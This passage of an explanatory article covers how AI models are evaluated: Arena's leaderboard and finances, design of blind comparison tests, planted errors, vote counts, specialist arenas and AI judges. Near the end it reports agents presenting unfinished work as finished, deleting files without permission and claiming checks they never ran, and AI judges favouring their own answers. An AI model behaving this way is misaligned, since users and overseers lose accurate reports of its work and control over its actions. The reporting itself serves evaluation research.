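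The 2025 figures are less certain, since each one alone is consistent or nearly consistent with no effect. The size of the effect also depends on how researchers count ties, because voters declared a tie in 44% of comparisons between two versions of a model but in only 35% of those between unrelated models. When each tie counts as half a win, the 2023–24 multipliers fall to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

The leaderboard hardly changed when Bakshi and colleagues corrected for the effect. The average model moved by 2.2 points and none moved by more than 8, because 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The error matters mainly to someone deciding whether to pay for a newer or larger version of a model they already use, since the published scores make the two versions look closer than direct votes between them do. They estimate that about 260 direct votes would give the win rate to within 3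 percentage points.

### Who pays for the leaderboard

Arena began as a university project but now sells evaluations to some of the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it launched a paid service that gives AI developers and other businesses a detailed analysis of how models perform, based on visitors' votes. By June 2026 the service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

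Investors have responded to this growth. Arena was valued at $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), an announcement by Cooley, the law firm that advised the company. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Arena raised another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

Arena may have a conflict of interest because it earns money from AI laboratories whose models it ranks. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, compares Arena to the audience-rating company Nielsen and says it sells users' preferences back to the laboratories. Customers pay according to how many tests, votes and prompts they use, so Sacra expects Arena's revenue to depend on how actively the laboratories test and release models. The strict limit on private versions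 that Singh and colleagues proposed could therefore cost Arena money if it charges for those tests.

Singh and colleagues raised a related objection before the paid service existed. They argued that visitors vote for free to support what they think is a public resource, but the companies with the most models in the test gain the most from those votes.

Arena presents itself as independent of the companies it ranks. In its October funding announcement, quoted in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena argued that fixed benchmarks stop working once models can recognise that they are being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use. Arena also has a commercial reason to keep its rankings honest, since laboratories would have little use for a leaderboard the public no longer trusted.

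No public evidence appears to show that a payment has changed a model's score. Outsiders can use the votes Arena releases to check its arithmetic for public models, but under the May 2025 policy, Arena may label any private models in the data only as "anonymous". Outsiders therefore can't tell from the votes how many versions a company tried before releasing the top-ranked one.

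## How to design a test that shows real differences

In a public arena, visitors choose the questions and companies choose which version of a model to enter. An organiser who controls both can avoid many of an arena's faults, but each vote costs more. The nearest published example is a medical study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). In it, 149 practising physicians compared answers from three general chatbots (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) and OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool, without knowing which system had written which answer. OpenEvidence, which had an interest in the result, supplied most of the questions and ran the survey, although the researchers do not work for the company.

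### New prompts, kept private

A model cannot have trained on a prompt written after its training ended. Feng and colleagues used questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June 2026. The survey started going out on 16 June, too soon for any of the models to have learned from those questions.

Test prompts are hard to keep secret because the organiser usually has to send them to the companies' servers to collect answers. Unless the companies agree not to keep them, the prompts stay secret only until their first use. Feng and colleagues later published their questions, answers and ratings, so other researchers can now check the analysis, but future models may train on the questions. An organiser who plans to repeat a test could publish a sample of the prompts and write new ones for each round. If a specialist takes 15 minutes to write a prompt and earns $31 an hour,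 the rate that Hwang and colleagues paid, 780 prompts cost about $6,000.

Feng and colleagues drew 100 questions from each of 36 medical specialties to keep common subjects from dominating. Half the questions included patient details. They did not sort the questions by difficulty. An organiser can do this by having two specialists grade how hard each prompt is before anyone sees the answers. If the specialists graded the prompts afterwards, the models' failures would influence which prompts counted as hard.

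The source of the prompts can matter as much as their age. OpenEvidence came first on all five of the study's criteria, and on accuracy its wins exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points. This margin fell to 14 points on questions from HealthBench, an existing medical benchmark. In an earlier study, by contrast, general chatbots did better than specialised tools on several criteria. Its questions came from an organisation's ChatGPT account, and 12 physicians from one institution scored each answer separately. In both studies, the questions came from users of the kind of tool that did best. Feng and colleagues suggest that clinicians use the two kinds for different purposes. An organiser comparing two products should therefore take prompts from both products' users, or from neither's.

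### Follow-up questions and altered prompts

A rater who can ask a follow-up question may discover that a fluent first answer lacks substance. For example, asking the imitation model that wrongly described REINFORCE to write out the algorithm step by step might have exposed the error.

Few people ask follow-up questions unless the test requires them. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 20% of conversations on its comparison site for clinicians went beyond one message. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) required at least three messages, and its participants typically exchanged six. Each message went to both models at once, which kept the two conversations on the same questions. But a participant who challenged a mistake in one answer would have confused the model that had not made it. Letting raters end with one separate question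 to each model would avoid this, though the two conversations would then differ slightly.

Altered prompts test whether a good answer depends on memorised text. The organiser changes a detail in a familiar prompt so that the correct answer is different. In the Monty Hall problem, a prize is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, and a host who knows where the prize is opens another door with no prize behind it. The contestant should switch to the remaining door. If the host instead opens a door at random and happens to reveal no prize, switching makes no difference. A model that repeats the standard solution will recommend switching in both cases.

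Raters need the correct answers to both versions, because many people get this problem wrong. The organiser then compares the win rates on the two versions. If the weaker model wins 50% of comparisons on the original prompts and 40% on the altered ones, a test needs about 390 votes on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two versions require similar knowledge, so this drop is better evidence of memorisation than a difference between unrelated prompts. It is not conclusive, because the altered version may also be somewhat harder.

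### Raters who know the subject

Specialists can notice differences that other people miss. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where researchers compare answers about scientific literature. Citations that supported an answer's claims made it more likely to win votes (a coefficient of 0.155), and irrelevant or contradictory ones made it less likely to win them (−0.154). On Search Arena, a similar test for the general public, both kinds helped about equally (0.29 and 0.27). The contrast is large, although the questions on the two sites differ and a language model decided which SciArena citations were relevant.

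Evaluators' expertise is less useful when they spend little time on each comparison. Feng and colleagues matched physicians to questions in their own specialty, but the typical physician took only 127 seconds to compare two answers on five criteria, which is barely enough time to read the answers, let alone look anything up.

Two physicians who judged the same pair of answers gave ratings within one step of each other on a five-step scale in 74% to 77% of cases. Two people rating at random would do so 52% of the time. On a stricter measure, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the physicians' agreement was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four criteria and 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify. Most researchers would consider the agreement on the first four criteria low, though Feng and colleagues call it moderate to high.

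Length may also have affected the accuracy ratings. Every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was longer, even GPT-5.5, which came last and wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. Longer answers may really have been more accurate, but only a separate fact-check could show this.

A better procedure has raters look for errors before they choose:

1. Before seeing the answers, the rater notes what a good one must contain.
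2. The rater reads both answers and asks the follow-up questions.
3. With a search engine and reference works open, the rater marks each error and says how serious it is.
4. The rater then chooses an answer and says how strong the preference is.

Hosking and colleagues found that people's overall scores reflected errors more closely when they had checked for errors first. This checking takes time. At ten minutes a comparison and $31 an hour, 1,000 comparisons take 167 hours and cost about $5,200, and physicians would charge more. Physicians are also hard to recruit. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 of them and 149 finished the survey, and those who accept such an invitation may not be typical of their profession.

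### Planted errors

An organiser can plant errors in some answers to measure how often raters catch them. A specialist takes a correct answer, changes one fact or step, and pairs the altered answer with the original. Raters see these pairs mixed in with the real ones and aren't told which are which. Some pairs should contain no planted error, to measure how often raters mark errors that are not there.

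A check with planted errors works best if raters mark the error itself. If they catch 30 of 100 planted errors, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. Votes alone can also be used to estimate the share of errors caught, since raters who miss the error should split evenly between the two answers, but the margin is then about 19 points.

The catch rate helps in interpreting a close result. In the earlier example, the better model won 54.5% of comparisons when raters noticed 30% of errors. Dividing its 4.5-point margin over 50% by that catch rate gives 15 points, so it would win 65% if raters noticed every error. But with only 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from 21% to 39%, and the corrected win rate from 62% to 71%. The organiser should therefore report the catch rate beside the result and not publish the corrected figure as a measurement.

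Errors planted to test evaluators need to resemble the mistakes that models make. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers nearly always marked down answers written for a different prompt, yet they missed most factual errors in confident answers. A test using only the mismatched answers would have shown that the workers were paying attention, but not that they could judge accuracy.

Existing checks on raters are often lenient. In *HELM Instruct*, a 2024 test by Zhang, Mai and colleagues, workers first rated 17 examples that the researchers had already labelled from 1 to 5. A rating within one point of the label counted as correct, and workers had to get more than 85% right. Someone who always answered 4 would have been correct on every example labelled 3, 4 or 5. Workers recruited through Scale AI also had to stay accurate on hidden test cases throughout the job, which comes closer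 to a planted-error check.

### Rules set before the first vote

The organiser should decide in advance how to count ties, which votes to discard and which comparison matters most. Feng and colleagues wrote their whole analysis plan beforehand, and the statistician did not know which system was which until the analysis was complete.

When Boubdir and colleagues combined several people's votes, they had to decide how close a split counted as a tie. After looking at how much their raters disagreed, they chose a threshold of 0.2 for models from the same family and 0.1 for models from different families. Both choices may be sensible, but a different threshold would have changed the number of ties, and their main result was a reduction in that number.

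Each company should enter one version, with its settings recorded. Settings can affect a model's results considerably. In LMArena's analysis of expert prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85 points higher with experts than with general users when it answered directly, but only about 52 points higher when it reasoned first. Recording the version can be difficult for some products. OpenEvidence publishes no version number, so Feng and colleagues could record only the date they collected its answers.

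They also turned off the randomness in the general chatbots' answers. This makes the test easier to repeat, but ordinary users get varied answers, some better than others. Generating several answers to each prompt and showing each rater one at random would be closer to normal use.

All the votes should come from the same few weeks. Chen and colleagues found that Arena's voters became harder to please over time, and the site also changes how often it shows each model. So votes from different months are not fully comparable, even for models that have not changed.

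### How many votes the test needs

The number of votes depends mainly on how small a difference the organiser wants to detect. By convention, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one when the models are equal. If the better model's true win rate is p, with ties left out, the test needs about

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

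votes that have a winner. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For p = 55%, n is about 780. Half as many votes would give only an even chance of detecting the difference.

Ties increase the number of votes a test needs. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, 10% of the votes on which model was better overall were ties, compared with 65% of the votes on trust, ethics and safety. The table shows how large a test would need to be at each rate.

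| Better model's true win rate | Votes with a winner | Total votes if 10% are ties | Total votes if 65% are ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 5,400 | 14,000 |
| 55% | 780 | 870 | 2,200 |
| 60% | 190 | 220 | 550 |
| 65% | 85 | 95 | 240 |

These figures apply only if every vote is independent, but votes on the same prompt tend to agree because all the raters see the same two answers. If m people judge each prompt and the correlation between their votes is r, the test needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many votes. With five people per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so detecting a 55% win rate takes about 1,720 votes, not counting ties. If each rater also judges ten prompts, and the correlation between one rater's votes is 0.05, the factor rises to about 2.65 and the number of votes to about 2,070.

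Adding new prompts gives more information than adding raters to existing ones. The organiser still needs two or more raters on some prompts to measure how often raters agree.

With 10% ties and one planted-error pair for every ten real ones, the total is about 2,530 comparisons. At ten minutes each, comparing two models takes roughly 420 hours and costs about $13,000. *HELM Instruct* paid its crowdworkers 76 cents for two ratings of one answer, before platform charges. At that rate, having one person rate both answers in every pair would cost under $2,000, but that price would not cover a specialist or ten minutes per comparison.

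### Results for each kind of prompt

A test full of hard prompts would not represent everyday use, but easy prompts shrink the measured gap between models. An organiser can deal with both problems by collecting extra votes on hard prompts, then weighting the results by how often hard and easy prompts occur in everyday use. The table compares two ways to divide 800 votes that have a winner, for a company where 20% of requests are hard.

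| Votes on easy and hard prompts | Margin of error on hard prompts | Margin of error overall |
|---|---|---|
| 640 and 160 | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 400 and 400 | 4.9 points | 4.0 points |

The equal division makes the result for hard prompts much more precise and the overall result only slightly less precise. Readers whose work is different can apply their own weights if the organiser publishes both win rates.

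Splitting votes into many groups leaves few in each. Feng and colleagues had 1,156 comparisons across 30 specialties and six pairs of systems, an average of about six for each pair in each specialty. They warn that the data cannot show which system is best in a single specialty such as cardiology.

### Separate ratings for each quality

*HELM Instruct* has raters score each answer separately, from 1 to 5, on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. The scores show how good each answer is, whereas a pairwise vote shows only which of two answers is better.

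Zhang and colleagues compared four models from 2023, using two groups of crowdworkers and two language models as judges. GPT-4 had the highest score in half of the 20 combinations of judge and criterion. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 was ahead on understandability and harmlessness, often narrowly, a difference that a single overall vote would have hidden.

None of the method's five criteria is accuracy, so a clear, complete but false answer could score well on most of them. Several models already scored close to the maximum for understandability, which left little room to tell them apart on that criterion. The prompts also came from published sets, including the Koala and Vicuna test questions, which later models may have seen in training.

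Separate questions about qualities such as trust or safety work only if the conversation gives people evidence to judge them by. The 65% tie rate on trust, ethics and safety may mean that the models were equally trustworthy, or that most people chose topics on which trust hardly came up. An organiser who wants to compare models on safety needs prompts that test it.

### Arenas for specialists

SciArena collected 20,832 votes on 47 models. The 102 researchers in its first stage each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. To limit the influence of style, SciArena prompts models for plain text and uses another language model to tidy each answer. Longer answers were still more likely to win, but the effect was smaller than on Chatbot Arena, with a coefficient of 0.141 compared with 0.25.

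Scores on SciArena range widely, from 1,151 for OpenAI's o3 to 830 for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The public version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked 37th of 38 models there, while an experimental version had entered Arena's leaderboard in second place. The two sites have different questions and opponents, so the difference in rank does not measure how much Meta's customisation helped on Arena.

Zhao and colleagues checked 133 votes from the wider research community on their site, SciArena, and considered 9% wrong and another 17% debatable. An outside review would be more convincing, since they were checking votes on their own site. SciArena also gives both models the same 30 passages from scientific papers, so it tests how well a model writes from good sources but not how well it finds them.

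MedArena is open only to clinicians, who ask their own questions. By November 2025 it had 1,571 votes from 357 people on 12 models, or about 24 votes for each pair, which is too few to separate similar models. Of the 153 votes that came with a reason, about a third mentioned depth and detail, and only a fifth mentioned accuracy. One clinician rejected an answer because it described a cell structure that was not in the image. Wu and colleagues did not ask clinicians to mark errors, so the other clinicians may have found none or may not have looked.

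### Panels that resemble the public

Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. They had 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain compare 28 models for a recommended £9 an hour, and weighted the results to match census data. The study used a language model to detect careless messages and warn the people who sent them. Fewer than 1.6% of participants received three warnings and had to leave.

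Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on overall preference, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Preferences differed more by age than by ethnicity or politics. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium was first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it fell from second to tenth.

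Many of the lower-ranked models had almost the same score, so small chance differences could move them several places. But chance would affect the ethnic and political groups too, so the larger shifts between age groups are probably real. A sampled panel can show whose preferences a ranking represents. However, its members are not specialists, and Petrova and colleagues let them choose their own topics, so easy prompts and missed errors remain problems.

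### Fact-checks beside votes

Since July 2026, Arena has offered a ranking that combines votes with automatic fact-checks. Arena takes a random sample of comparisons and extracts every claim that a web search could settle. AI search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true. The model whose claims have the higher average probability wins the fact-check, by a margin that depends on the difference. The scores are those that best fit the votes and fact-checks together, minimising

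(1 − w) × error in predicting votes + w × error in predicting fact-checks

plus a small penalty on extreme scores. The default weight w is 25%.

The first analysis covered more than 2 million claims. On the text leaderboard, 87% of claims were true and answers averaged five claims each, so there were about two false claims for every three answers. Preference and factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as w increased. OpenAI's models generally rose or held their position, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or stayed the same.

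The averages can mislead because they don't show how many false claims an answer makes or how serious they are. An answer with two false claims out of 20 scores higher than one with a single false claim out of five, and a wrong publication date counts as much as a wrong drug dose. Arena never marks a model down for making no claims, and relies on the votes to penalise unhelpful answers. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* warns that the checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what is most useful to people.

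### Arena's measures of agents at work

Blind comparison is impractical when an agent works for an hour on one task, because few people would supervise two agents doing the same job. Arena instead gives each session to one model, chosen at random, and records what happens. As of November 2026, Arena's Agent Arena Index averages four measures with equal weight:

- how often users confirm that a task is complete
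- whether users express more praise or more complaint
- how often the model's next attempt succeeds after a user corrects it
- how quickly the model recovers from its own mistakes in bash, a program that runs typed commands

For each measure, a model's score is its average result minus the result expected from a model picked at random. The volume is large, with 160,480 tasks in one week of 2026, but the scores are relative, so a strong new model lowers the others' scores.

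Because the index weights its measures equally, recovery from bash mistakes now makes up a quarter of it, even though Arena found that only 41% of sessions that week ran any bash commands. The service may also replace a model mid-session if its response is likely to fail, and Arena does not explain in its guide how the index treats such sessions.

User confirmation has the same weakness as a vote: users can approve work that is wrong. Arena noticed that agents sometimes present unfinished work as finished. In October 2026 it introduced a second index that counts these cases, along with actions the user did not authorise and false statements about what the user said. The index covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions. Arena reports that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have done checks they had not done. A user who believed such a claim would have marked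 the task as a success.

### AI judges

Language models are much cheaper judges than specialists, but they often disagree with specialists about individual answers. The best AI judge that Zhao and colleagues tested, o3, chose the same answer as the researcher 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two researchers chose the same answer 82% of the time, though on a different sample. *Ideation Arena* (2026), in which 105 researchers compared AI-written research proposals, reports agreement scores of 60% to 73% for 14 AI judges.

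Averages over many answers can be more reliable. In *HELM Instruct*, GPT-4's ratings of single answers correlated with those of the two groups of crowdworkers at 0.66 and 0.56. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the ratings over each set of prompts, the correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.90. The reliability of averages also depends on the subject. *Before the Action* (2026) compares an AI judge's ranking of 16 models with a ranking by experts. The order of the models matched for almost every pair in finance, but for only about three-quarters of pairs in biomedicine.

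AI judges also prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do, according to Arena. Feng and colleagues gave their physicians' task to the three general chatbots. All three generally agreed with the physicians about the best system, but not about the rest. Gemini's rankings put 73% of pairs in the same order as the physicians' rankings, Claude's 63% and GPT-5.5's only 40%, which is worse than chance. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the three judges' rankings matched the physicians' order on 47% of pairs. These percentages are imprecise because there were only four systems to rank, but they give no reason to replace the physicians.

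An AI model may be more useful for listing suspected errors, with sources, and leaving the decision to a person. The organiser can test this by giving the list to a random half of the raters and comparing how many planted errors each half catches. The list should include a few false alarms. If raters accept those too, they are deferring to the model, and their votes partly reflect the model's list rather than their own judgement.

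### Disagreement and answers nobody can check

Specialists can disagree even after careful work, so a critic may ask why their verdict should count for more than anyone else's. In SciArena's repeat tests, researchers who judged the same answers again after at least two weeks repeated their verdict 94% of the time, while two different researchers agreed 82% of the time. Carelessness therefore explains only part of the disagreement, and much of the rest probably comes from differences in what researchers value. A test can report those differences by publishing the split and the reasons for it. Where raters disagree about a fact, a third specialist can look it up.

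Some answers may be too hard for any rater to judge. Arena argues that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts, and a specialist cannot verify a 10,000-line program in ten minutes. For these cases, the organiser should use tasks whose outcome shows whether the answer was right, such as a program that must pass hidden tests or a forecast about an event next month. The organiser should report these results beside the votes, broken down by the same task types and difficulty levels. If two models tie in the votes on hard programming prompts but one passes twice as many hidden tests, the raters probably failed to notice that its programs work more often.

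Many valuable answers can't be judged by a clear outcome. A business plan may fail because of bad luck, and nobody learns how the rejected plan would have done. Raters can still check a plan's figures and sources separately, with or without an AI assistant, but a plan can be bad even if all its facts are correct.
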